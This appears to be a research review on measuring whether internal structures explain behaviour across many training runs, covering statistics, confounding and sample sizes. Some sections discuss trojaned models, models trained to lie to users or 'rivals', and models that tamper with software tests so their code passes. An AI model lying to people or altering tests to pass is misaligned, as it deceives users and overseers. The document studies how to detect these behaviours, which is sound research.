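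The 21 cake models come closer to a cross-run test, because the settings stayed fixed when the data order changed. One could subtract each method's average and correlate what remains, but the remaining differences in behaviour are no larger than sampling error, leaving little to predict. Szablewski and colleagues suggest training models at several strengths of the same behaviour, which would create real differences. The amount of training could then confound the comparison, since it could change both the internal measure and the behaviour.

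### Thousands of clean and trojaned models

A much larger collection of models comes from TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. A trojan, or backdoor, is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, a coloured shape on a traffic sign might make an image classifier mistake it for a different sign. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, for tasks that include image recognition, language and malware detection.

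The organisers gave research teams a labelled set of models for building detectors, then scored the detectors on a set they kept secret. Teams could submit an entry roughly every 12 hours, which let them gradually tune a detector to the secret models, so the organisers held back a third set to check for this. New training runs serve the same purpose in a cross-run test.

Whenever possible, the organisers trained each model from scratch with its own seed, because this made trojans harder to detect. Models fine-tuned from a single source keep similar weights, so a detector can look for unusual changes relative to that source. Training large language models from scratch was too expensive, so all 194 of them were fine-tuned. Most model organisms of deception are also fine-tuned, which may make their planted behaviour easier to find than behaviour that developed over a whole training run.

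Differences in the models' general quality confounded detection throughout the programme. A detector might flag a model because the model often misclassified one kind of image, whether or not it had a trojan. The organisers tried to reduce the problem by making every model as accurate as they could. Even so, in nine of the first twelve rounds, 4 to 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. In some rounds, these models tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately misleading inputs. In one round, half of them were trained on the same set of grocery reviews.

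Reese and colleagues call these models candidates for "natural vulnerabilities", weaknesses that nobody planted but that an attacker could exploit like a trojan. They did not establish that the models had such weaknesses. Some of the apparent false alarms could therefore be correct detections of these weaknesses, and others could be reactions to an unfamiliar dataset.

### Assigning the behaviour at random

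If researchers choose at random which models to plant a behaviour in, the models with and without it won't differ systematically in their seeds or in anything else settled beforehand. Unlike a comparison between seeds, random assignment therefore guarantees that any consistent difference between the two groups comes from the planting.

In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020), the researchers randomly chose the architecture, trigger type and share of poisoned data for each trojaned classifier of handwritten digits. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) instead trained 15 models for each of 144 combinations of settings. Repeating each combination lets researchers separate the effect of a setting from the variation between runs.

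Discarding models afterwards can undo some of the benefit. In the study with random settings, the researchers dropped trojaned models whose accuracy on images with the trigger was below 90%. On clean images, the 405 trojaned models they kept had an accuracy of 97.4% ± 6.5, compared with 98.6% ± 0.9 for the 405 clean models. A detector could therefore have found some of the trojaned models just by looking for low accuracy on these images. TrojAI had another 28,235 models left over, which either missed its accuracy requirements or were surplus.

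Even perfect random assignment would not show that a particular structure produces the behaviour, because researchers assign the training data, not the structure. Poisoned data could strengthen an attention head and also create a trojan that doesn't use the head. The head would then differ reliably between the groups, but ablating it would leave the trojan intact. The same problem arose with the toxic persona feature.

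The share of models with the planted behaviour is also artificial. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half of all models have trojans, 90% of the models it flags will be trojaned, but that falls to less than 1% if only one model in a thousand has a trojan.

### Deception probes on separately trained models

Deception probes try to detect lying from a model's activations. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested two such probes and two other lie detectors on 31 open models that they prompted to lie and 13 that they trained to lie. They count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes the opposite. They also surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and, in most of them, found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of their false statements.

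They therefore trained model organisms whose beliefs they could check. One acts on a belief that the user is female. It uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. It states the belief openly in its chain of thought. On new tasks where the user's gender was relevant, versions of this model built on the newer of two base models used the planted belief 78% of the time.

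The detectors did much worse on trained lying than on prompted lying. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for a probe applied to the model's answer, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for a probe applied to its reply to the question "did you lie?" A classifier based on the model's answers to unrelated questions fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but this detector had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had used the chain of thought to verify the lies.

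Training explains only part of the drop. The answer probe's AUROC was still 0.75, so it ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its fixed cutoff separated them badly. It also did poorly when Cooney and colleagues produced the gender behaviour with a prompt instead of training, so it seems to detect this kind of lie poorly in general. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused that probe's decline.

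The 13 organisms differ in behaviour and base model, so these results can't show how much a probe's accuracy depends on the seed. Jayabahu, however, repeated an experiment with three training seeds. A prompt gave Gemma 2 9B a secret number, 0 or 1, and then an "ally" or a "rival" asked for it. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals. With all three seeds, the model learned to lie to rivals every time.

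A probe for the true number, trained only on conversations with allies, had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. It ranked almost every pair of cases the wrong way round. One might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth, and the agreement between seeds would seem to confirm it. But with allies, the true number and the number the model should give are always the same, so the probe could have learned either. With rivals they are opposites, and for any fixed probe

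$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{required answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

A score near zero for truth therefore means a score near one for the required answer. When Jayabahu trained probes on both kinds of conversation, the probes identified the true number perfectly with every seed. They may only have read a copy of the number retained from the prompt, and they had about twice as many training examples, but the truth was present in the activations. Repeating an experiment with new seeds doesn't protect against a flaw in the measure that affects every run.

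Jayabahu also found that training a new probe for each condition can create differences that are not in the model. Across 14 prompts given to one unchanged Llama model, newly trained probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe trained on another prompt stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, both kinds of probe scored 1.000 with allies, but with rivals the new probe scored 0.080 and the reused one 0.986. Comparing runs usually requires a new probe for each run because the coordinates differ, so this instability could be mistaken for a difference between runs. Reusing one probe is not always safer, though. On a task where the model had to infer the number, a reused probe scored as low as 0.282, while new ones reached 1.000.

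The deception rate can be misleading as well. Two Llama models trained with different step and batch sizes gave false answers to rivals 100% and 46.5% of the time. The second model gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret number was, so it was wrong about half the time. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting deception rates separately for each true answer. Across all the models and training methods, the deception rate did not predict the ally-trained probe's score, but these models differed in much more than their seed.

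### Deception that nobody planted

Deception planted in training may look different inside a model from deception that arises on its own. Cooney and colleagues made their deceptive models by prompting a model to deceive, then training it without the prompt on lightly edited versions of its outputs. They warn that the trained models probably still resemble prompted ones, and that lying that emerged at another stage of training could be represented quite differently inside the model. Smith and colleagues add that fine-tuning shapes what a model does more directly than what it believes, so a model trained to deceive may have learned only a reflex.

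*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trained probes on spontaneous and instructed deception and tested how well the probes trained on each kind detected the other. The experiments also showed that a direction that identifies lies does not necessarily control whether the model lies.

Smith and colleagues see some promise in less ambitious targets, such as models that learn to alter software tests during reinforcement learning so that their code passes. They suspect this tampering is usually a reflex, which would make it a poor substitute for strategic deception. But researchers could train models with many seeds in the same environment, count how often each run tampers with the tests, and check whether an internal measure predicts the rate.

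## When a correlation across runs misleads

Suppose researchers train fifty models that tamper with software tests at different rates, and a measure of some structure inside the models predicts well how often each one tampers. That structure might still have no effect on tampering, or might even reduce it.

### A shared cause inside the network

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. For a cross-run test, it needs to include the training seed, the structure M that the claim is about, the rest of the network's internals U, and the behaviour B. Arrows run from the seed to both M and U, because the seed influences every weight, and from U to B, because U also affects behaviour. There may also be an arrow from U to M, because they develop together during training. The interpretability claim is that there is also an arrow from M to B.

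A simple example shows how large a correlation can be without that last arrow. Treat U as a single quantity, such as how well the model has learned to recognise harmful requests, and measure everything on a scale where the average run scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Suppose that

$$M = 0.8\,U + \text{noise}, \qquad B = 0.8\,U + \text{noise},$$

with separate, independent noise in each equation. Runs with a high U tend to have both a high M and a high B. The correlation between M and B is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which would look like a strong result in a cross-run test. Yet changing M in a finished model would do nothing to B.

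Now keep the equation for M but let the structure work against the behaviour:

$$B = 0.9\,U - 0.2\,M + \text{noise}.$$

The route through U contributes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the correlation and the direct effect contributes −0.2, so the correlation is +0.52. Across runs, a model whose M is one standard deviation higher has a B that is 0.52 standard deviations higher on average. But raising M by the same amount inside one model would lower B by 0.2 standard deviations. The sign-matching heads in the parentheses models may be a real case of this reversal. The correlation can also hide a real effect. If M raised B by 0.2 and the route through U contributed −0.2, the correlation would be zero.

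Such a shared cause might also explain why movement along the persona vector for one trait predicted other traits.

### Why a random seed does not randomise the structure

The seed's randomness may not solve this problem the way a coin toss does in a drug trial. If the coin decides who is offered the drug and affects health in no other way, any consistent difference in health between the two groups must come from the drug. This holds even when some patients ignore the offer. Statisticians call the coin an instrumental variable, and they estimate the drug's effect by dividing the coin's effect on health by its effect on drug-taking.

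A seed fails as an instrumental variable for M because it also affects behaviour through the rest of the network. A coin toss that decided a patient's diet and exercise as well as their drug would fail as an instrument for the drug for the same reason. In the second example, suppose U averages one standard deviation higher in one group of seeds than in another, and the noise averages out. M is then 0.8 higher in the first group, and B is 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.74 higher. Dividing the difference in B by the difference in M gives an estimated effect of about +0.93, when the true effect is −0.2.

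Seeds don't come in natural groups. With one run per seed, the instrumental-variable estimate is the slope of the ordinary regression line through the runs, which is 0.52 here. Treating the seed as an instrument therefore adds nothing to the plain correlation.

Comparing seeds still rules out differences in data and settings as confounders, but not differences inside the network.

### Forty measures and ten thousand networks

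The best precedent for this kind of test concerns accuracy rather than refusal or deception. Networks that fit their training data equally well can differ in their generalisation gap, how much worse they do on new data of the same kind. Theorists had proposed many measures that should rise and fall with this gap, each computed from a network's weights or outputs. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 of them in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They chose three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width and dropout rate, and trained an image classifier for every combination, 2,187 in all. Repetitions and a second dataset brought the total to over 10,000.

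"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" examines how well various measures of a trained network predict its generalization gap, the difference between its performance on training and test data. A training setting can change both a measure and the gap, so the two can correlate even if the measure has no effect on the gap. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical measure that detects only a network's depth and ranks networks of the same depth at random. Its rank correlation with the gap across all the models would be 0.362, higher than for most of the real measures the paper discusses. The paper therefore also computes correlations within small groups of models that differ in only one setting, and averages the results. By this method, the hypothetical measure scores 0.11.

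The table shows four of the real measures. A positive number means that a larger value goes with a larger gap, as theory predicts.

| Measure | All models | Only depth differs | Only dropout differs | Average over seven settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound (how much the layers can stretch their input) | −0.537 | −0.908 | −0.762 | −0.434 |
| Inverse margin (how narrowly the right answer wins) | 0.124 | 0.758 | −0.593 | 0.121 |
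| Sharpness (how easily changes to the weights spoil the fit) | 0.400 | 0.816 | −0.359 | 0.398 |
| Sharpness, with changes scaled to each weight's size | 0.484 | 0.824 | 0.148 | 0.516 |

The spectral bound comes from a mathematical guarantee about generalisation, but its correlation with generalisation was strong and had the wrong sign. Sharpness did reasonably well on both summary scores, but its correlation had the wrong sign when only dropout changed.

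The main objection of Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, is that an average can hide such failures. They argue that a theory of generalisation should be judged by the setting where it does worst. They compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as two layers against three, and trained ten networks with different seeds in each setting. They then counted how often each of 24 measures ranked two networks in the wrong order. Every measure had at least one pair of settings where it was wrong for every combination of seeds.

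They also discarded comparisons in which the gap differed by less than the noise in measuring it. Of 4,000 comparisons between networks of different width, only 328 remained. Jiang and colleagues did not apply this filter, so some of their correlations may partly reflect noise.

A measure's worst case shows where it stops working, though judging the measure by that case alone is harsh, since some measures got the direction right in most settings. For example, most measures worked well when the amount of training data changed, but nearly all did poorly when width changed. *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) makes the same criticism.

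Dziugaite and colleagues also give an example of a measure that can predict errors without causing them. For a simple linear classifier, a provable upper limit on the error rate rises with the length of the weight vector. Multiplying all the weights by ten after training makes the vector ten times as long but doesn't change the classifier's answers. The length can therefore help predict errors only because the training data influences both.

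These studies mostly varied settings rather than seeds. In their strictest test, Jiang and colleagues held at most two settings fixed at a time, to limit computation. Fixing all seven would have left no variation to analyse. A cross-run test with many seeds per setting can fix all seven, so it avoids the confounders that most worried Jiang and colleagues, but U can still confound it.

### Pooled settings and discarded runs

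Combining runs with different settings can reverse the sign of a correlation, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Suppose three runs with a low learning rate have structure scores of 1, 2 and 3 and refusal rates of 30, 28 and 26%. Three runs with a high learning rate have scores of 5, 6 and 7 and refusal rates of 50, 48 and 46%. The correlation between structure and refusal is −1 within each group but +0.85 across all six runs.

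Simpson's paradox, in which the trend across all models runs opposite to the trend within groups of them, occurs in real populations of networks. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021) found it among image classifiers that differed in depth and regularisation settings, taken from a competition to predict generalisation. The paper criticises Dziugaite and colleagues for not considering it. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) found a similar reversal in translation models, which arose from including models trained with unusually large learning rates.

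The remedy is to analyse each setting separately, or to subtract each setting's average as with the 75 refusal runs. Both methods leave less variation to analyse, and the result may hold only for the settings tested. Neither method removes a shared cause that varies from seed to seed, so both examples with U would give the same correlations even if every run had identical settings.

Discarding runs can also create a correlation. Suppose M and B are unrelated, and a team keeps only the top half of its runs on a quality score to which M and B contribute equally. A run that is low on one can pass only if it is high on the other. If both are normally distributed, their correlation among the remaining runs is about −0.47. Public models have usually passed some such selection, and outsiders rarely see the runs that failed. A fair test must therefore include every run, or exclude runs by a rule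 chosen before anyone has looked at the behaviour. For the two unstable PolyPythias runs, the rule might be a limit on spikes in training loss.

Picking the best and worst runs for closer study carries a different risk, because their scores may be mostly luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* examined this with 60,000 image classifiers at each of several training lengths, splitting the test images in two. After long training, runs that did well on one part barely did better than average on the other. The gaps on HANS were far too large to be this kind of luck, but smaller differences in refusal or sycophancy could be. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the runs with one set of prompts and comparing them on another.

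### Adjusting for training progress

Some runs learn faster or better than others, which could both strengthen M and change B. One can control for this by adding a measure of general progress, such as training loss or ordinary accuracy, to a regression of B on M. If U could be measured perfectly, the regression would recover the true effects in the two examples, zero and −0.2.

An imperfect measure of U leaves much of the error in place. If the measure of progress correlates at 0.8 with U, the estimated effect of M in the first example is still 0.39. In the second it is +0.24, so even the sign is wrong. General progress is also only part of U, since two runs with the same loss may differ in how they represent the request or how later layers respond to it.

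Adjusting for a variable such as loss can also remove a real effect. Suppose a structure helps a model learn grammar, which lowers its loss. Comparing only runs with equal loss would then hide much of the structure's effect.

Jiang and colleagues built the adjustment into the training. They trained each network until its loss fell to 0.01 and discarded those that never got there, fewer than 5%. The remaining networks still finished with tiny differences in loss, and these had a correlation of 0.149 with the generalisation gap. That is as high as the correlation for some of the measures they were testing.

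### New runs and a predictor that sees only behaviour

Testing a forecast on new runs exposes chance patterns but doesn't rule out a shared cause. In the first example, the correlation of 0.64 would reappear in every new batch of runs because the shared cause is present in each. Success on held-out runs shows only that M reliably predicts B under that training procedure.

A separate check is whether the internal measure adds anything to what behaviour alone shows. Karvonen and colleagues made this comparison within single models and found that agents with activation-reading tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Their system, CHIVE, searches a model's responses for unexpected behaviour, such as an odd coding mistake. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. For example, if misleading parameter names in code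 caused a mistake, renaming the parameters should prevent it. Agents with a tool could query it five times before predicting the effect of an edit.

All three tools had helped in earlier tests on models with planted behaviours. The negative result held for two target models and three families of predicting agent. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' output nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never mentioned that one caused the other. Usually both were already visible in the transcript. The agents therefore had to guess at causes from things that occurred together, and a correlation across runs presents the same difficulty.

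Most of the behaviours were simple, and Karvonen and colleagues caution that more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations. Their explanations are also claims about how prompts affect behaviour, not about the computation inside the model. So the result shows why a behavioural baseline is needed, but not that internal measures are useless for comparing runs.

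For refusal, the baseline could be each run's refusal rate on familiar requests. If that rate predicts refusal on unfamiliar requests as well as the strength of the refusal direction does, measuring the direction has no practical benefit, though the direction could still be part of the mechanism. Beating the baseline doesn't prove that it is, since M would also help to predict B in the first example. An internal measure is most useful where behaviour on tests is a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, such as when a model detects that someone is testing it.

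### Ablation in every run

Ablation removes U's influence on M, because the experimenter now sets M. In the first example, ablating M would leave B unchanged in every run, which would show that the correlation of 0.64 is not due to M causing B. In the second, ablation would raise B in the runs that had the most of M. Repeating the ablation in every run also gives a stronger test than ablation or correlation alone. If M produces B, the runs with more of M should lose more of B when M is removed.

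*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) is a position paper that sorts claims about refusal by the evidence they need. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out that confounding also occurs inside a single model. Activations in one layer may predict refusal only because an earlier layer represents something that affects both. Intervening on the later layer rules this out, but it doesn't show that the layer is necessary, because other components might be able to produce the same behaviour. A steering direction that reliably causes refusal may also mix several concepts.

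Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. This was a pilot study, and it interpreted verbs like "encodes" as causal, though some researchers use them loosely. But the same looseness would matter in a report on a cross-run test, because "runs with a stronger direction refuse more" and "the direction makes runs refuse more" need different experiments to support them.

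Joshi and colleagues would also ask when a causal effect carries over to new conditions. For example, an effect found in one run may be weaker in another. Repeating the ablation in every run tests this directly, at least for runs of the same kind.

An ablation also needs a control, usually the removal of randomly chosen parts, and a single random choice can mislead. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) used random attention heads as its control and repeated the ablation with eight new draws in two models. In OLMo 1B, the results all fell within about one percentage point. In Pythia 1B, the original draw gave 36% on a test of induction, while the eight new draws averaged 8%. The paper recommends at least five draws when the control has a large effect or one with an unexpected sign.

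### Circuits that change and findings in random networks

Before comparing circuits between runs, researchers need to know how much their estimates vary within one run. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this in three trained models (GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama). For each of three simple tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, they drew 100 random resamples of the prompts and searched for the circuit again on each one. They measured the similarity of two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either one.

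Resampling the prompts produced circuits with an average overlap of only 0.56, although the model never changed. Paraphrasing the prompts instead gave an average overlap of 0.80. The choice of search method mattered even more. On one task, two reasonable versions of the search produced circuits in the same Llama model that overlapped by less than 0.1.

Part of the instability comes from the fast approximations these searches use. But when Méloux and colleagues calculated the effect of each connection exactly in GPT-2 small, it still varied a lot from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often around half the average. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its resamples overlap by at least 0.8 on average.

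An overlap of 0.56 between the circuits of two runs would therefore not be evidence that the runs differ. That overlap has to be compared with the overlap between repeated estimates from the same run. Using the same prompts and search settings for every run would remove some of the noise, but the results might then depend on those choices.

An interpretability method can also find structure in an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to human emotions because the analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues did something similar by giving 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT with random weights. A simple probe on its activations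 could predict better than chance whether a review was positive. The probe presumably picked up information about the words, which passes through even an untrained network.

Méloux and colleagues propose running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network as well, and counting a finding only if the trained network scores clearly higher. In a cross-run test, this would mean computing the structural measure on each run's initial weights. If the scores are as high before training as after it, the measure isn't picking up anything the model learned. They call this test "a very low bar". It removes findings that have nothing to do with training, but a structure that forms as a side effect of training would still pass.

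### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

The most direct remedy is to change the structure while the model is learning. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this for grammar in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They also checked the correlation across finished runs, which makes their study unusually useful.

As BERT learns to predict hidden words in a text, some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. One head may attend from a noun to the adjective that describes it, another from a verb to its object. Chen and colleagues measured this structure by picking the best head for each relation and counting how often its strongest attention linked a word to the correct partner. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a test of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it gives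 the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

Grammatical attention appeared abruptly in each of three runs, at around 20,000 training steps, and scores on BLiMP jumped soon afterwards. This order fits the idea that grammatical attention makes grammatical ability possible, but something else at that stage of training could have caused both.

Chen and colleagues then compared the 25 finished MultiBERTs, which differ only in their seed. They found no significant correlation between the attention measure and either BLiMP scores or the model's success at predicting hidden words. They report $R^2$ values of −317 and −2,821, which can't come from an ordinary fitted line because its $R^2$ is never below 0, so these values don't show how weak the relationship was. With 25 runs, they could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.3. Still, anyone relying on this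 comparison would have had no reason to think the structure mattered.

To manipulate the structure, they added a term to the loss that training tries to reduce:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(x_i, x_j).$$

The sum runs over all pairs of grammatically related words in the text, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention between the two words in any head. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure by penalising this attention, while a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps, each averaged over three seeds.

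| Grammatical attention | Prediction loss | Accuracy on BLiMP | Score on other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |

Suppressing the structure lowered grammatical accuracy by seven points, and the sudden jump on BLiMP never happened. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. That conclusion is a little strong, since the suppressed models remained well above 50%, and Chen and colleagues note that these models eventually represented some of the grammar in other ways.

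Poor general quality doesn't by itself lower the BLiMP score. The promoted models were considerably worse than the suppressed ones at predicting words and at the other language tasks, yet their grammar was as good as normal. This is good evidence that the penalty didn't harm the suppressed models' grammar just by making them worse in general.

The promoted models may also help explain the missing correlation, because they had more grammatical attention than usual but no more grammatical ability. Chen and colleagues suggest that grammatical attention only has to reach a certain threshold. If all 25 MultiBERTs were above it, the remaining differences in attention would not affect their grammatical ability. The attention structure would then be like head A in the table of invented refusal rates, which can't explain why the runs differ because every run has it. A missing correlation across finished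 runs is therefore weak evidence against a mechanism, and removing the mechanism entirely shows little about ordinary variation between seeds.

The timing of the intervention also mattered. Briefly suppressing the structure at the start of training slightly improved word prediction and made the structure form sooner once the penalty was gone, although this advantage faded with longer training. After longer suppression, the structure never formed as abruptly as usual. The worst results came from lifting the penalty while the suppressed models were partway through learning an alternative strategy, which seems to have relied more on distant words. A researcher who intervened at only one point in training could therefore have concluded that the structure was harmful, vital or irrelevant, depending on the point chosen.

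Changing the loss can also introduce confounding, because the penalty may alter more than its target. Grammatically related words are often neighbours, and the suppressed models paid less attention to nearby words in general, so this might be why their grammar was worse. Chen and colleagues accept that the true cause could be something closely associated with grammatical attention, but they point out that when they shifted the timing of the jump in attention, the jump in ability still followed it.

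Jiang and colleagues had decided against adding a training term to promote their own measures, for two reasons. The term can make training harder in ways unrelated to the measure. It may also show no benefit, even when the measure matters, if ordinary training already pushes the measure in the same direction. The second reason could apply to the promoted models here.

Researchers could extend this by training many BERTs, each with a randomly chosen $\lambda$, and measuring how grammar changes as the structure gets weaker. This would be much closer to the coin toss in the drug trial than varying the seed is, because $\lambda$ targets one structure. But $\lambda$ would be a valid instrument only if it affected grammar through that structure alone. To check this, researchers would need a second penalty, on attention to neighbouring words that aren't grammatically related.

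## How many training runs a test needs

Chen and colleagues used the 25 MultiBERTs, which gave them about a 30% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 between grammatical attention and grammatical ability. They would have needed about 85 runs for an 80% chance.

### Counting runs instead of prompts

The sample size of a cross-run test is the number of training runs. Testing three models on ten thousand prompts each gives three precise refusal rates, but a graph of refusal against some internal structure still has only three points. Even if the structure is unrelated to refusal, the two measures have a 1 in 3 chance of ranking three runs in exactly the same or exactly the opposite order. With five runs, the chance falls to 1 in 60.

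Using more prompts makes each run's result more precise but doesn't reduce the real differences between runs. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model with six seeds and, for each seed, divided the error rate for the worst-served accent by the rate for the best-served one. They then enlarged the test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings and balanced the accents, which made the uncertainty due to the choice of recordings nine times smaller. The ratio's standard deviation between seeds hardly changed, going from 1.27 to 1.22.

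Saving more checkpoints from a run does not increase the number of independent runs. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats all checkpoints from one run as repeated measurements of that run. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) likewise uses the training seed as its unit of analysis, and notes that 200 evaluation questions are not 200 independent seeds.

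### Detecting a correlation of a given size

The number of runs needed depends on the true correlation $r$, the significance level and the statistical power. A standard approximation is

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{\text{significance}} + z_{\text{power}}}{\operatorname{atanh} r}\right)^2 + 3, \qquad \operatorname{atanh} r = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

The formula uses atanh, a transformation devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher. Sample correlations have a lopsided distribution when the true correlation is strong, but their atanh is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. If $r$ is 0.5, its atanh is 0.549, and the formula gives just over 29, which rounds up to 30 runs.

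| True correlation | Share of variance explained | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 85 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 30 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 14 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 10 |

The formula also gives the smallest correlation that a given set of runs is likely to detect. With ten runs, the true correlation has to be about 0.79 for an 80% chance of detecting it. The next table applies this to several run populations. Subtracting the average for each model size or data recipe reduces the number of independent differences, so the 75 refusal runs provide only 50.

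| Run population | Runs | Smallest correlation detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| An experiment with five seeds | 5 | 0.96 |
| PolyPythias, one model size | 10 | 0.79 |
| MultiBERTs | 25 | 0.54 |
| PolyPythias, all five sizes, size averages subtracted | 50 | 0.40 |
| Refusal runs, recipe averages subtracted | 75 | 0.38 |
| Transformers that turn statements into questions | 79 | 0.31 |
| BERTs fine-tuned on MNLI | 100 | 0.28 |

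These figures are approximate, especially for five runs. The formula is a large-sample approximation and assumes that the two measures jointly follow a normal distribution, as *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* points out.

It is hard to know in advance which row of the first table applies, and published correlations are a poor guide if they come from few runs. Brain research has had the same problem. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) used brain scans from about 50,000 people to check how strongly differences in brain structure or activity correlate with differences in behaviour. Small studies had reported correlations above 0.2, but the largest correlation between a single brain measure and a behaviour that replicated was 0.16. A typical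 brain imaging study had about 25 participants. With a sample that small, chance alone could shift a correlation by up to about 0.5 in either direction, and the studies that happened to overestimate it were the ones that found a statistically significant result.

A cross-run test with few runs would filter its results in the same way. With ten runs, an observed correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be significant, so if the true correlation is 0.3, any significant positive result will be more than twice the true value.

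Training runs might show much stronger correlations than people do, since they share their data and every setting except the seed. Researchers can also design a study to make the correlation stronger. *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* (Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2024) examined how the amount of grey matter in the brain changes with age. A reliable result required fewer than 100 people when the sample included many young and many old participants, but about 200 when most were middle-aged.

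The equivalent for training runs would be to study runs with an unusually large or small amount of the structure. Researchers can't tell which seeds will produce these before training, but if the structure forms early, they could stop the average runs at that point and finish only the extreme ones. They would have to choose runs by the structure alone, without looking at the behaviour. The correlation would be higher than among ordinary runs, so they should report that it comes from extreme runs.

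### Noisy measures

Noise in either measure weakens the correlation that researchers observe:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{structure}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{behaviour}}}.$$

A reliability of 1 means that repeating the measurement ranks and spaces the runs in exactly the same way. If the true correlation is 0.7 and the two measurements have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the observed correlation will be about 0.45, which raises the number of runs needed from 14 to 36.

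To estimate the reliability of a refusal rate, researchers can compute the rate separately from each model's odd-numbered and even-numbered answers and correlate the two halves across runs. If this correlation is $c$, the reliability of the full set of answers is $2c/(1+c)$, so halves that correlate at 0.6 imply a reliability of 0.75. Chang and colleagues used this method to correct the correlations between their refusal profiles. Dividing an observed correlation by the square root above estimates what the correlation would be without noise. The division also widens the confidence interval, so the correction doesn't reduce the number of runs needed.

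Reliability depends on both the number of answers and how much the runs really differ. Suppose a misalignment rate has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points, as estimated for the runs by Nghiem and colleagues. If the runs' true rates also have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, the reliability is 0.5, and four times as many answers would raise it to 0.8. If the runs hardly differ, even a precise measure will have low reliability. When gender bias scores varied a lot between Pythia seeds, Van der Wal and colleagues attributed the variation to small benchmarks and poor test items, and doubted that the models' biases really differed that much.

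Structural measures can be noisy too. For example, Méloux and colleagues found unstable circuits. Researchers can estimate a structural score's reliability by recomputing it for every run on a fresh set of prompts.

### Searching many features

If researchers test 1,000 irrelevant features at the 5% level, about 50 will correlate significantly with the behaviour by chance. The strongest correlation can look very convincing. With ten runs and independent features, it would typically be about 0.88, positive or negative.

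The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 features, a result must reach the 0.005% level, and detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 83 runs instead of 30. The requirement grows slowly after that. A sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, the size used to find the toxic persona feature, would need about 140 runs.

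These complications add to one another. In the example where noise reduces a correlation from 0.7 to 0.45, searching through 1,000 features raises the requirement from 36 runs to 104. The increase can be much larger when correlations are weak. Marek and colleagues estimated that detecting the strongest 1% of their associations (above 0.06) takes about 2,200 people without a correction for multiple comparisons and 9,500 with one.

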